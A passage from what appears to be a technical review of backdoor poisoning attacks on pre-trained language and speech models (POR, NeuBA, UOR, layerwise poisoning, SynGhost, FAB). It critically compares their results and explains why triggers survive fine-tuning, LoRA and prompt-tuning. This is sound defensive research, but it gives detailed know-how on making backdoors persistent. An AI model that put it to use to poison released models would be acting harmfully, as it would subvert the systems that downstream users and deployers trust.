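On seven of the nine datasets, one or two insertions were usually enough. The two spam datasets needed more, even though Shen and colleagues use spam filtering to illustrate the threat. Long texts dilute a trigger, but length can't be the whole reason, since the average Enron message is only about 9% longer than the average IMDB review and needed more than three times as many insertions. The number of insertions also varied a lot between triggers. On Ling-Spam, the best trigger needed 2.85 on average and the worst needed 9.73.

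Shen and colleagues give no control for these counts. They don't say how often a clean BERT changes its label after five or ten insertions of the same odd word. The low counts are still convincing, since one insertion into a film review would rarely change a clean model's label. The spam results are harder to interpret, because repeating a strange word many times might itself make a message look more like spam.

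Shen and colleagues also poisoned five other language models (XLNet, BART, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ALBERT) and fine-tuned them on the Amazon reviews. The average number of insertions ranged from 1.00 to 3.13. Some classifiers average the vectors of all the tokens instead of using the marker's vector. When they trained that average towards V, the attack worked on these classifiers too, with 1.00 to 1.29 insertions on average. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of classifier the victim will build can plant a trigger for each. In a BERT with both triggers, the averages were 1.41 and 1.68 insertions.

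In named-entity recognition, the model labels each token as part of a person's name, a place and so on, or as no entity. The set A therefore has to include every token, so a trigger changes the vectors of the whole text. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned model on CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text. Accuracy over all tokens fell from 99.71% to 73.13% when a trigger was present. Accuracy over the tokens that belong to names fell from 98.47% to 0% with one trigger and to 0.05% with the other.

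Most of the names were now labelled "no entity" because the head assigned that label to the attacker's vector, the same single-label pattern as before. Overall accuracy stayed fairly high only because most words in a news story aren't names. The attack therefore works almost perfectly for hiding names, but it doesn't make the model label a place as a person.

### NeuBA builds the vector into pre-training

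Zhang and colleagues use no frozen copy. They add a second task to ordinary pre-training and minimise

L = L_BD + L_PT

L_PT is the usual pre-training loss on clean data, for a task such as guessing hidden words. L_BD, the backdoor loss, pulls the representation of each input containing a trigger t towards a vector v_t assigned to that trigger. The attack uses six triggers, whose vectors lie far apart. The triggers are rare words or odd patterns, chosen because fine-tuning data would seldom contain them.

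To protect clean performance, POR trains the poisoned model to match the original's outputs on clean text, whereas NeuBA lets those outputs change as long as the model stays good at its pre-training task. NeuBA therefore needs a suitable task for each kind of model. For image models, Zhang and colleagues used object classification on ImageNet, with small chessboard patches in the corner of the picture as triggers.

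They then fine-tuned two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, for sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and spam detection. They fine-tuned two image models, VGGNet and ViT, to tell organic from recyclable waste, cats from dogs, and one traffic sign from another. The success rates ranged from 91.9% to 100% with BERT and from 96.7% to 100% with RoBERTa, and were 100% for every label with both image models. The models did about as well as unpoisoned ones on clean inputs.

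These headline rates favor the attack because every task has just two labels, which six triggers have a good chance of covering, and because each rate is the best available for its label. Zhang and colleagues write that they take the best rate for each label "in different seeds", but they also report a mean and standard deviation over five seeds, which a single best run wouldn't have. They probably picked the best trigger for each label in each run and then averaged over the runs. Either way, the rates apply only to an attacker who can test all six triggers on the finished model and use the best one for each label.

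The random seed sometimes changes how well a trigger works, as well as which label it produces. For BERT on film reviews, the success rate of NeuBA's best trigger for the label "negative" averaged 93.05% over five fine-tuning runs, with a standard deviation of 13.69 points. Since no run can exceed 100%, four runs must have been close to 100% and one between about 65% and 69%. The same calculation for the "no" label in toxicity and spam detection gives one run in five at roughly 60% to 67%.

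Shen and colleagues tested the poisoned BERT that Zhang and colleagues had released, and averaged the success rate over all six triggers instead of picking the best. The average was 31.0%, against 78.3% for POR with the same triggers. One NeuBA trigger succeeded 98.7% of the time, and none of the other five reached 30%. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to, because one excellent trigger and five poor ones give a high best rate and a low average.

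Trying to cover both labels can fail, as it did in a variant of VGGNet that uses batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values to make training more stable. After fine-tuning, all six triggers always produced "organic" in the waste task and "give way" in the traffic-sign task, so no trigger could make the model call organic waste recyclable. Zhang and colleagues guess that the network stored the backdoor in its normalization layers, and that the change of data between pre-training and fine-tuning then biased it towards one class. This resembles the spam filter with a bias of 0.7, which classified both v and −v as "spam".

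### Letting training choose the vectors

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *UOR* that vectors chosen by hand may leave large parts of the representation space empty, so that some labels never get a trigger. Their attack fixes no vectors in advance and requires only that texts with the same trigger end up close together and texts with different triggers far apart.

They make one poisoned copy of a set of clean texts for each trigger. With three triggers this gives four groups, counting the clean texts as a group of their own. They then train the model with a contrastive loss, which compares texts with one another instead of with a preset answer:

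L_p = −average over i and p of log [ exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i·z_a/τ) ]

Here z_i is the representation of text i, p is another text from the same group, and a runs over all the texts except i. The product z_i·z_p is large when the two vectors point in the same direction, and τ, which Du and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. The fraction is close to its maximum when the representation of text i is similar to those of its own group and no others. Minimising L_p therefore pulls each group into a tight cluster and pushes the clusters apart, with their positions determined during training.

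Like POR, UOR penalises any difference between the poisoned model's representations of clean text and those of a clean model. The full loss is L_p + λL_c, where L_c is this penalty and λ is 1. Du and colleagues prefer this penalty to NeuBA's approach because the pre-training task varies from one model to another. A second version, UOR-G, also uses the contrastive loss to search for more effective trigger words.

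They compared the attacks on eleven classification tasks using two measures. Success per trigger is the share of texts that a trigger sends to its own label, averaged over the triggers. Success per label takes the best trigger for each label, counts a label that no trigger reaches as zero, and averages over the labels. The table shows their average results for fine-tuned BERT, weighting every task equally.

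| Attack | Success per trigger (%) | Success per label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean BERT) | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| NeuBA | 28.1 | 24.4 |
| POR-1 | 79.4 | 46.5 |
| POR-2 | 86.4 | 61.8 |
| UOR | 89.9 | 81.5 |
| UOR-G | 93.0 | 91.1 |

Du and colleagues give lower averages for success per label: 22.8 for NeuBA, 35.4 for POR-1, 48.0 for POR-2, 68.8 for UOR and 83.6 for UOR-G. Their formula is a plain average over tasks, but their numbers match an average that counts a task with 14 labels seven times as much as a task with two. The ranking is the same either way.

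UOR, which replaces POR-2's preset vectors with learned ones, raised success per label by about 20 points and success per trigger by less than 4. Nearly all of its gain therefore comes from reaching more labels, which helps an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer. POR-2 works almost as well for an attacker who will accept any wrong answer.

In abusive tweet detection, POR-2's triggers sent 100% of the texts to their label, but its success per label was only 50% because all three triggers had landed on the same one of the two labels. UOR had the same problem, with 99.31% per trigger and 50% per label. Only UOR-G reached both labels, though its success per trigger was lower, at 75.17%. Spreading the clusters evenly before fine-tuning evidently doesn't guarantee that the boundary learned during fine-tuning will separate them. Du and colleagues similarly explain that UOR-G isn't the best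 method in every setting because different ways of adapting a model change its representation space differently, and the attacker can't plan for all of them.

Du and colleagues may have tested too weak a reproduction of NeuBA. On film reviews, they measured a success per label of 7.0%, barely above the 4.9% of a clean BERT, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 100% and 93% for the two labels. Picking the best trigger can't explain a gap this large, since success per label also uses the best trigger. The difference in training may explain it. Zhang and colleagues ran 40,000 steps with 160 texts each, while Du and colleagues list five passes through the data for the older attacks and 15 for UOR. UOR's extra training could also account for some of its lead over POR.

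Du and colleagues also tested a multiple-choice task in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. They measured how often each model chose any wrong continuation (the untargeted rate) and how often it chose the attacker's continuation (the targeted rate). With triggers present, these rates were 37.91% and 6.74% for the clean BERT, and 66.13% and 33.87% for UOR-G. The poison raised the two rates by nearly the same amount, 28 and 27 points. UOR-G's untargeted rate is about twice its targeted rate mostly because the clean model already had a similar gap.

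Even 66.13% is below the 75% error rate of random guessing among four options. Du and colleagues don't explain why the attack is so much weaker here than in ordinary classification. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice head usually scores each option separately and picks the highest. A fixed vector then gives an option a fixed score, but whether the model chooses that option still depends on the other options' scores.

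## Why does fine-tuning leave some poisons in place?

When a company fine-tunes a poisoned model, the loss depends only on the company's own messages. These normally don't contain the trigger, so removing the poison does nothing to lower the loss. The poison weakens only to the extent that changes that improve the model's answers to ordinary messages also disrupt the mechanism the poison depends on.

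### One step of fine-tuning

Let θ stand for all the model's parameters and L_FT(θ) for the loss on the victim's data. Let L_P(θ) be the poison's loss, which is low when triggered inputs produce what the attacker wants. The gradient ∇L is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, giving the rate at which a loss rises as that parameter increases. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the parameters to

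θ′ = θ − η∇L_FT(θ)

If the step is small, the poison's loss changes almost linearly:

L_P(θ′) ≈ L_P(θ) + ∇L_P(θ)·(θ′ − θ)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

L_P(θ′) − L_P(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_P(θ)·∇L_FT(θ)

The dot denotes the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. For example, a model could have two parameters, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a poison gradient of (2, −1).

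| Fine-tuning gradient | Inner product | Change in the poison's loss | Effect on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | −3 | +0.03 | weakens |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −0.01 | strengthens |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | none, to first order |

RIPPLe, the targeted attack from 2020, builds this inner product into the attacker's own training loss.

The formula has a gap where the attacker has done the job well. At a minimum of L_P the poison gradient is zero, so the first-order change is zero whatever the victim does. The next term is then the one that counts:

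½η² gᵀHg

where g is the fine-tuning gradient and H describes the curvature of L_P. At a minimum this term can't be negative, so a step can leave the poison alone or weaken it but can't strengthen it. The term also grows with the square of the learning rate, which is a reason to expect large steps to do disproportionate damage.

In practice, attackers minimise the sum of the poisoning loss L_P and a loss L_C that protects clean performance. At a minimum of this sum, the two gradients cancel, so ∇L_P = −∇L_C. If the victim then trained on exactly L_C, the inner product of the two gradients would be −‖∇L_P‖², and the first step would weaken the poison unless ∇L_P was zero. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken a poison even when the attacker knows the victim's task perfectly.

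This analysis covers a single step, but fine-tuning takes thousands. Most language models are also trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient, so Adam's update should replace −η∇L_FT in the formula.

### A trigger the victim never trains on

BERT begins by replacing each token with a vector called its embedding, which it looks up in a table with one row per token. Write E_w for the row of token w, and e_i for the embedding used at position i of the fine-tuning data. The gradient for that row is

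∂L_FT/∂E_w = Σ_{i: w_i = w} ∂L_FT/∂e_i

The sum covers only the positions where w occurs, so if the trigger token is absent from the fine-tuning data, the gradient is exactly zero. The task loss then never changes that row, however long the victim trains.

Weight decay can still change the embedding row of a token that never appears in the fine-tuning data. This common setting shrinks every parameter at each step, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. With η = 0.00002, λ = 0.01 and 10,500 steps, roughly five passes through the film reviews in SST-2, the row loses about 0.2% of its length and keeps its direction. The row also receives a gradient in language models that reuse the embedding table to predict the next token, because the loss then depends on the probability of every token in the vocabulary, including absent ones.

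The layers above the embedding table matter much more. Every token passes through the same attention and feed-forward weights, so fine-tuning on ordinary messages changes how the model processes the trigger even if none of them contain it. To find which part of their model held the poison, Shen and colleagues swapped embedding tables between a clean BERT and one poisoned with POR, then compared the representations of 200 clean and 200 triggered texts. The poisoned encoder with clean embeddings still gave triggered texts the attacker's representation (cosine similarity 1.00), while the clean encoder with poisoned embeddings gave them representations that didn't resemble it (−0.02).

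So the poison was in the layers that fine-tuning updates. If the embedding is unchanged, the trigger enters the encoder as it did before, but the encoder's response to it can still change.

### How far a representation can drift

As the spam filter with head weights (0.4, −0.1, 0.2) showed, a small drift in the triggered representation need not change the label. Suppose a larger drift takes the representation from (1, 1, 1) to (0.6, 0.9, 0.5). The score is now

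0.4 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.25

which is half the original 0.5, but the label is still "spam". The mean squared error that POR minimises has risen from 0 to 0.14, while the attack success rate hasn't changed at all.

If the head's weights stayed fixed, the representation would have to move at least 1.09 to reach the boundary. When the representation moves by d, the score changes by w·d, which can't be larger in size than ‖w‖‖d‖. Here ‖w‖ is about 0.46 and the drift has a length of about 0.65, so even in the worst direction the score would have fallen by only 0.30. Fine-tuning also changes the head's weights, which moves the boundary, but a triggered representation that starts far from the boundary has more room for both changes.

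An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can succeed where a targeted attacker fails. Suppose the drift carries all triggered messages over the boundary together. This defeats an attacker who needed the label "spam", but the filter still makes mistakes, now on different messages, because triggered spam reaches the inbox. To end the untargeted attack, fine-tuning has to separate the triggered representations again so that the content of each message affects its label. This is a better argument for untargeted persistence than the number of wrong answers, although it doesn't help an attacker who cares about only one kind of message.

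### Rare triggers and common ones

Zhang and colleagues tested whether rarity protects a trigger by sorting BERT's tokens into four levels. Level 1 contained tokens that appear in the fine-tuning data. To define the other levels, they linked each token to the 500 others with the most similar embeddings. Level 2 contained the tokens linked to level 1, and so on. They sampled six tokens from each level as NeuBA triggers.

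Level 1 triggers did much worse after fine-tuning than the others, with an average success rate below 20% on the Enron spam data. Levels further from the fine-tuning vocabulary had higher average success rates and less variation.

The zero-gradient argument predicts that level 1 will differ from the other levels, but not that levels 2 to 4 will differ from one another, because their tokens all have a gradient of zero. Those differences presumably come from the shared layers, because a change that affects one embedding will tend to affect similar ones. Another possible explanation for the poor results in level 1 is that the poison was already weaker before fine-tuning began, because common words occur in the clean text that the attacker trains on.

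Shen and colleagues found almost the opposite with POR. Their triggers were nine ordinary words that occurred between 128 and 40,124 times in the 8,000 Amazon reviews used for fine-tuning. The most frequent word needed the fewest insertions to flip a label (1.72 on average), and the least frequent needed 3.46. They concluded that frequency may not matter.

Other experiments suggest that the choice of words matters somewhat. The nine common words needed 3.03 insertions on average, while sets of rare words, short tokens, surnames and book titles averaged between 1.90 and 2.40 on the same reviews. Each set had its own poisoned model, so the gap could partly reflect differences between the models.

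The behavior of the most common trigger word may also reconcile the two papers. The word occurred about five times per review in the fine-tuning data, but a few occurrences weren't enough to make the model produce the attacker's vector. Shen and colleagues had inserted each trigger five times per text while poisoning the model, so the real trigger was probably an unusually high density of the word. That density may have been rare in the reviews even though the word itself was common.

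A word's relevance to the task had a clearer effect. In another poisoned model, fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of reviews, the trigger "great" needed 8.40 insertions and "bad" needed 14.8. Three neutral words needed only 2.13 to 4.28, although one of them appeared more often than "great" or "bad". This fits the gradient formula, which adds up the effect on the loss at each occurrence of a word. A neutral word can occur thousands of times with little effect on the loss, but the model has to learn that "bad" signals a negative review. An exception was "disappointed", which needed only 2.58 insertions despite expressing sentiment.

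### Larger steps and more data

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a poisoned BERT at different learning rates. On all three language tasks, the attack success rate fell significantly as the learning rate rose. They suggest a high learning rate as a possible defence but note that it can also harm clean performance. Their image model, VGGNet, was less sensitive to the learning rate, so the effect varies by architecture.

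More fine-tuning data can also weaken a poison. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one poisoned BERT model on sets of 1,000 to 512,000 Amazon reviews. Most triggers stayed equally effective on the smaller sets, but began to need more insertions at 128,000 reviews. At 512,000, the attack no longer worked.

Repeating the same data had a much smaller effect. Over 25 passes through one training set, most triggers weakened a little in the early passes and then levelled off. Once a model fits its training data, L_FT is close to its minimum and its gradient is close to zero, so further passes hardly move the parameters, while new examples still produce gradients that do. Training for longer on a few thousand messages therefore protects a victim much less than training on several hundred thousand, but few companies can collect that many for a single task.

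### Putting the poison in early layers

The poison's location in the network may matter too. An ordinary poisoning loss and the victim's fine-tuning loss both act on the last layer's output. Linyang Li and colleagues argue in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* that both losses therefore change mainly the upper layers, where fine-tuning can overwrite the poison. To avoid this, they train every layer to respond to the trigger.

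They take the special marker's vector at each layer i, called h_i for a clean text and ĥ_i for a triggered one. A single classification head F predicts a label from each of these vectors. With Y as the correct label and Y_T as the attacker's, the loss is

L = Σ_i [ ℓ(F(ĥ_i), Y_T) + ℓ(F(h_i), Y) ]

(The printed equation swaps h_i and ĥ_i, evidently by mistake.) The attack is targeted and needs labelled data from the victim's task or a similar one.

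The table compares it with ordinary poisoning, which applies the same kind of loss only at the top. The figures are label flip rates in per cent after three passes of fine-tuning, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the sentiment datasets (SST-2 and IMDB) and 0.00005 for the spam datasets.

| Poisoned on | Fine-tuned on | Clean model | Ordinary poisoning | Layerwise poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
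| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 56.5 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 8.9 | 14.4 | 51.0 |
| IMDB | IMDB | 8.6 | 17.7 | 44.0 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 8.6 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| Ling-Spam | Ling-Spam | 0.7 | 82.1 | 81.2 |
| Enron | Ling-Spam | 0.7 | 44.2 | 79.2 |
| Enron | Enron | 0.4 | 33.6 | 48.4 |
| Ling-Spam | Enron | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The layerwise poison survived fine-tuning much better than the ordinary one in five of the eight cases. Layerwise poisoning made no difference when the attacker and the victim both used Ling-Spam, and neither poison survived the move from Ling-Spam to Enron. The sentiment results are also a stress test, because they include learning rates above the 0.00002 to 0.00005 that Li and colleagues give as the normal range for BERT. On SST-2, all the poisons they tried remained effective at a learning rate of 0.00002. The ordinary poison's flip rate fell below 50% by a learning rate of 0.00007,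 while the layerwise poison remained effective until the learning rate was too high for the model to learn its task properly.

They applied the head to the marker's vector at each layer of a fine-tuned model to see where the poison had survived. The early layers still responded to the trigger, and the response weakened only in the top few. This agrees with their account, but the test measures each layer's behaviour, not how far its weights moved. The layerwise loss also trains the poison at twelve points instead of one, so some of the advantage might come from more intensive poisoning rather than depth.

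NeuBA shows that a poison near the top can survive gentle fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues reset BERT's pooler, a small layer between the encoder and the head, to random values before fine-tuning. On Enron, this cut the attack's best success rates for the two labels from 99.2% and 92.5% to 26.7% and 1.9%. They infer that BERT stores the backdoor mainly in its top layers. Early layers may protect a poison better, but this backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning almost intact at a learning rate of 0.00002.

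### Attention to the trigger

Shen and colleagues offer another explanation, based on BERT's attention weights. When they added a two-token trigger to a short positive film review, the poisoned model classified it as negative. In layers 7 to 12 of that model, the special marker put a lot of attention weight on the trigger's first token, but in a clean BERT it put very little there.

The marker hardly attended to the second token, but the attack didn't work without it. The first token alone never produced the attacker's vector, however many times it was repeated. In the first three layers, the first token attended to the second, so the model seems to combine the two early and pass the result to the marker later. This might explain how a trigger made of familiar pieces can survive fine-tuning, since the fine-tuning data could contain each piece many times but never the combination.

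Shen and colleagues call manipulated attention the leading factor in the attack's success. Their evidence is thin, because attention maps for a handful of sentences don't establish that the attention causes the output. A stronger test would force the attention weights on the trigger back to their clean values and check whether the attacker's vector disappears. Explaining persistence would also require comparing those weights before and after fine-tuning to see whether the triggers that lost attention were the ones that stopped working.

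### Translations that did not last

Pre-training poisons don't always survive fine-tuning. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) taught a German-to-English system to translate the German for "immigrants" as "illegal immigrants". They added between 2 and 8,192 examples of the bad translation to a pre-training set of about 197,000 sentence pairs, then fine-tuned the system on about 361,000 pairs of news commentary. The fine-tuning set contained between 2 and 1,024 correct translations of the word.

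After fine-tuning, the system produced the malicious translation at most 3% of the time, and almost never in most settings. These figures are averages over thirteen doses of poison, and the smallest doses would have done little even without fine-tuning. Still, an average of 3% means that no single dose can have succeeded more than 39% of the time, and a dose could reach 39% only if all the others failed completely.

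The low rate had two causes. When the fine-tuning data had 16 or more correct examples, the correct translation replaced the poisoned one. With four or fewer, the system couldn't produce the word "immigrant" at all, so it couldn't produce "illegal immigrant" either. An untargeted scoring function would count those failures as successful attacks, even though they come from forgotten vocabulary, not the poison.

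This study is a harder test than most BERT experiments. The victim's data contained the trigger with the right answer, so fine-tuning directly trained the model against the poison. Fine-tuning also used more data than pre-training, and Xu and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.0005 for their systems, 25 times the one used for NeuBA. Their attack could only add sentences to the training data, whereas POR and NeuBA used custom training losses. The result shows that pre-training alone doesn't make a poison permanent, but it doesn't contradict the finding that triggers can survive when they are absent from the fine-tuning data.

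Models also forgot correct examples. When Xu and colleagues put correct translations in the pre-training data and malicious ones in the fine-tuning data, the correct translations gave little protection against the attack.

### Triggers made of grammar

If absence from the fine-tuning data protects a trigger, one made of ordinary language should be easier to forget. *SynGhost* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason earlier attacks on pre-trained models rarely used inconspicuous triggers. Its own triggers are sentence structures, which can work without any token being absent from the victim's data. The victim may well train on sentences with the same structure and correct labels.

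The SynGhost paper presents this as background, however, and its main experiments don't compare how quickly models forget the two kinds of trigger. Inconspicuous triggers can evidently last through fine-tuning, since in those experiments SynGhost had success rates of 85.20% to 99.96% on 17 tasks and beat POR, which uses odd words as triggers, on 14 of them.

These results are inconclusive, partly because of two features of the experiments. SynGhost trains the representations of different structures to form separate clusters, much as UOR does with words, so its triggers had an advantage over earlier ones. The victim also seems to have fine-tuned only the middle and upper layers. Cheng and colleagues attribute large drops in clean accuracy on two tasks to the small number of trainable parameters. Having fewer trainable parameters also gives fine-tuning fewer ways to disturb the poison.

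### Which weights the victim can change

Limiting the trainable weights is now common because fully fine-tuning a large model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the released weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. *SynGhost* reports LoRA results for six tasks, and on five of them the attack's success rate was higher than in the main experiments. On Ling-Spam it rose from 86.45% to 100%.

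*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) addresses this difference directly. Full fine-tuning removes more of a backdoor, it argues, because it overwrites the poisoned weights themselves. With LoRA, those weights stay as the attacker released them. The paper treats them as the sum of a clean component and a poisoned one:

W_pre = W_clean + W_pois

The added matrices could in principle cancel W_pois, but this would require finding the directions that matter to the backdoor, which is usually difficult without extra tools. The paper's alternative is to strengthen the clean component until it outweighs W_pois. In the first-order formula, LoRA limits the step to a small set of directions, so a conflict between the two gradients outside that set has no effect.

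*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studies overlap between old and new training in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks. In 115 experiments, a defender fine-tuned a poisoned agent to give a harmless response to a new trigger, and this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this method deliberately installs a second backdoor to displace the first. The old backdoor never survived when the two triggers were of the same type, as one would expect if similar triggers rely on the same weights. When an agent contained up to four backdoors at once, the procedure erased only about 36% of them.

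## What must the attacker assume about the later task?

BadPre, POR and NeuBA are task-blind attacks. Fendley and colleagues contrast these with task-aware attacks, in which the attacker knows something about the downstream task. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a task-aware attack called TrojanLM, in which the attacker has a small share of the data for the victim's task, such as 2.5%.

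Many researchers don't specify which kind of attacker they assume, so Fendley and colleagues infer it from the experiments. If researchers poison a dataset for one task and measure the attack on models fine-tuned with that dataset, their attacker must have known the task. Fendley and colleagues ask researchers to state this assumption in future papers, and it affects how to interpret a result. For example, layerwise poisoning did well when the attacker and the victim both used Ling-Spam, but failed when the victim used Enron.

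Cheng and colleagues sort attackers by access. A white-box attacker has the victim's training data and model, while a gray-box attacker knows the architecture and the task but not the data or the fine-tuning method. They class task-blind attacks as black-box, which is a little misleading because the attacker sets every weight in the released model and is ignorant only of what the victim does next.

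### What a task-blind attacker still needs

The attacker has to control the released weights and get somebody to download them. The attack takes little computing. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023), a paper mainly about defending against these attacks, reports poisoning a standard-sized RoBERTa in under 25 minutes and a large one in under 70, on a single graphics card.

The victim's new layers must also use the representation that the attacker poisoned. POR, for example, needs different versions for classifiers that use the special marker's vector, average all the token vectors, or label each token separately. So an attacker who doesn't know the task can ignore what the labels mean but still has to guess which vectors the victim will use.

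Most of these attacks work best if the triggers are absent from the fine-tuning data, although POR worked with some common words as triggers. The fine-tuning must also be moderate, since enough clean data can remove the poison.

Finally, somebody has to put triggered inputs into the finished system. An attacker who wants a particular label must also be able to query the system, as Wei and colleagues assume. The attacker doesn't always need direct control of the input. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) tested their attack, FAB, by playing speech mixed with a siren through a loudspeaker one metre from a microphone. A speech recogniser built on their poisoned model got 80.7% of the words wrong, against 25.1% for one built on a clean model.

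The table compares the main attacks. All of them need control of the released weights and a way for triggers to reach the finished system.

| Attack | What the attacker knows about the task | What the victim must read | Triggers | How the victim adapted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadPre | nothing | any vector the damage reaches | rare words | fine-tuning |
| POR | nothing | the vector the attacker replaced | mostly rare words, some common ones | fine-tuning |
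| NeuBA | nothing | the vector the attacker replaced | rare words or patterns | fine-tuning |
| UOR | nothing | the representation the attacker clustered | rare words, or words found by search | fine-tuning |
| SynGhost | nothing | the representation the attacker clustered | sentence structures, which the victim's data may contain | partial fine-tuning, LoRA |
| FAB | nothing | the last layer, or a weighted sum of layers | everyday sounds | new layers on top, or fine-tuning for speech recognition |
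| BadBone | similar data and the label mapping | the original output classes | patterns in images | learned prompt, frozen weights |
| TrojanLM | a sample of the data, or similar data | the language model's output | combinations of ordinary words | partial or full fine-tuning |

### The number of classes

Suppose a downstream task has C classes of equal size, and a trigger gives every input the same label. That label is correct for 1/C of the inputs, so the untargeted success rate is

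1 − 1/C

Now give the attacker six triggers, each of which lands on one of the C labels at random, independently of the others. A targeted attacker needs at least one of them to land on a chosen label. Each trigger misses it with probability 1 − 1/C, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − 1/C)⁶

An untargeted attacker who can try all six triggers on an input fails only if all six produce the correct label, which has probability (1/C)⁶.

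| Classes | One trigger gives a wrong label | At least one of six gives a wrong label | At least one of six gives the chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9999% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 99% | almost 100% | 5.9% |

The last two columns agree for two classes because only one wrong label exists. Each additional class gives the untargeted attacker another wrong label that counts as success, and gives the targeted attacker's triggers another unintended label they could produce. A targeted attacker would need 5 triggers for 2 classes, 29 for 10 and 299 for 100 to have a 95% chance of reaching a chosen label.

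The calculation assumes that both attackers use the same poison and that it survives fine-tuning perfectly, so this advantage isn't evidence that untargeted poisons are harder to remove.

Real triggers are not independent either. The last column also gives the average share of labels that six independent triggers would reach. This share is called label coverage, and Cheng and colleagues list it among the measures for task-blind attacks. POR-1's triggers had lower coverage than independent ones would. Unequal class sizes also change the first column. If 1% of a company's mail is spam, a trigger that always produces "not spam" is wrong on only 1% of messages, but a spammer may care only about those spam messages.

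### Frozen weights and learned prompts

A victim who uses prompt-tuning leaves the downloaded weights frozen and trains a small set of extra vectors, called a soft prompt, that steer the model towards the task. Wei and colleagues tested two versions. P-tuning adds trainable vectors to the input and trains about 0.01% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. P-tuning v2 adds them at every attention layer, which raises the figure to between 0.1% and 3%.

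Wei and colleagues first compared prompt-tuning with fine-tuning on a four-topic news dataset, using a RoBERTa model poisoned with POR. The attack success rate fell gradually on the fine-tuned model as the training set grew, but stayed high on the prompt-tuned one. After training on 6,000 examples, the representations of triggered texts were still close to the attacker's vector in the prompt-tuned model but had moved far from it in the fine-tuned one. They conclude that prompt-tuning is "immune to catastrophic forgetting".

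Their larger experiment shows that freezing the weights doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds. They poisoned two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa with six triggers per model, then trained prompts for six classification tasks. They used POR, NeuBA and BToP (a similar attack that fixes the vector of a masked word).

| Attack | Prompt method | Model and task pairs with a success rate above 99% | Lowest success rate |
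|---|---|---|---|
| BToP | P-tuning | 20 of 24 | 76.33% |
| NeuBA | P-tuning v2 | 9 of 24 | 11.11% |
| POR | P-tuning v2 | 10 of 24 | 18.76% |

The measure of success favors the attacker, because Wei and colleagues inserted each of the six triggers in turn and counted a success if any of them caused an error. If each trigger always produces one fixed label, two triggers with different labels are enough for a success rate of 100%, however many classes there are.

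The rates must also leave out inputs that the model already got wrong. In the case with a rate of 18.76%, the prompt-tuned BERT misclassified about 42% of restaurant reviews without any trigger, so an ordinary error rate could hardly have been so low. The lowest rate in the table, 11.11%, comes from a case that Wei and colleagues describe as a complete failure of the attack, so it shows roughly how often one of six odd words changes an answer when the poison isn't working.

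Wei and colleagues conclude that P-tuning is more vulnerable than P-tuning v2, and P-tuning's much smaller prompt is a plausible reason. But they attacked P-tuning with BToP, which poisons the masked word that P-tuning reads its answer from, and P-tuning v2 with POR and NeuBA, which poison the special marker. The experiments therefore matched each attack to the vector the victim reads, even though the attacker is assumed not to know the head or the prompt network. An attacker without that knowledge would sometimes poison the wrong vector.

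The weak results under P-tuning v2 may come from the vectors it adds at each layer. The poisoned weights stay the same, but the added vectors change the weights' input, so the model may no longer produce the attacker's vector. Text length probably matters too. All four cases in which BToP fell short of 99% were on Enron. Wei and colleagues inserted each trigger only once, whereas Shen and colleagues had needed about five insertions to flip an Enron message.

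Class balance can hide a successful attack. In a collection of text messages, about 13% of them spam, POR changed the label of only 21.62% of the messages when BERT-large used P-tuning v2. Wei and colleagues also give the average of the rates for the two classes, which was 52.40%. Write s for the rate on spam and h for the rate on legitimate messages. Then

0.13s + 0.87h = 0.2162

(s + h)/2 = 0.5240

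and the solution is s ≈ 0.94 and h ≈ 0.11. The triggers got about 94% of the spam past the filter and blocked about one legitimate message in nine. An overall success rate of 22% would look like a failure, but a spammer would be delighted with it.

### Adapters and other small updates

The evidence on other kinds of parameter-efficient tuning is mixed. Fendley and colleagues cite two papers in which such tuning weakened poisons or made models forget them. In one of the two, normalising gradients between layers helped a poison persist. They also cite papers in which poisons survived parameter-efficient tuning, including LoRA.

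These results could all be right, because parameter-efficient attacks put the poison in different places. If it is in downloaded weights that the victim freezes, training can only compensate for it by changing other parameters. If it is in a small downloaded adapter that the victim keeps training, every update changes the poisoned parameters. Some of the LoRA attacks in the review poison the adapter, so their results are little evidence about a poisoned base model. SynGhost is closer to that case because it poisons the pre-trained model, and its success rate was mostly higher with LoRA.

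### Which layer the victim reads

Yun and colleagues tested the guess about representations most directly. They worked mainly with HuBERT, a speech model whose 12 transformer layers turn audio into representations for many later tasks. They argue that an attacker who doesn't know the task has little choice but to make the attack untargeted, because no single label would make sense for every task. For example, speech recognition outputs words, while speaker identification outputs a person's identity.

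FAB resembles POR. Its loss is

L = κ L_back + L_benign

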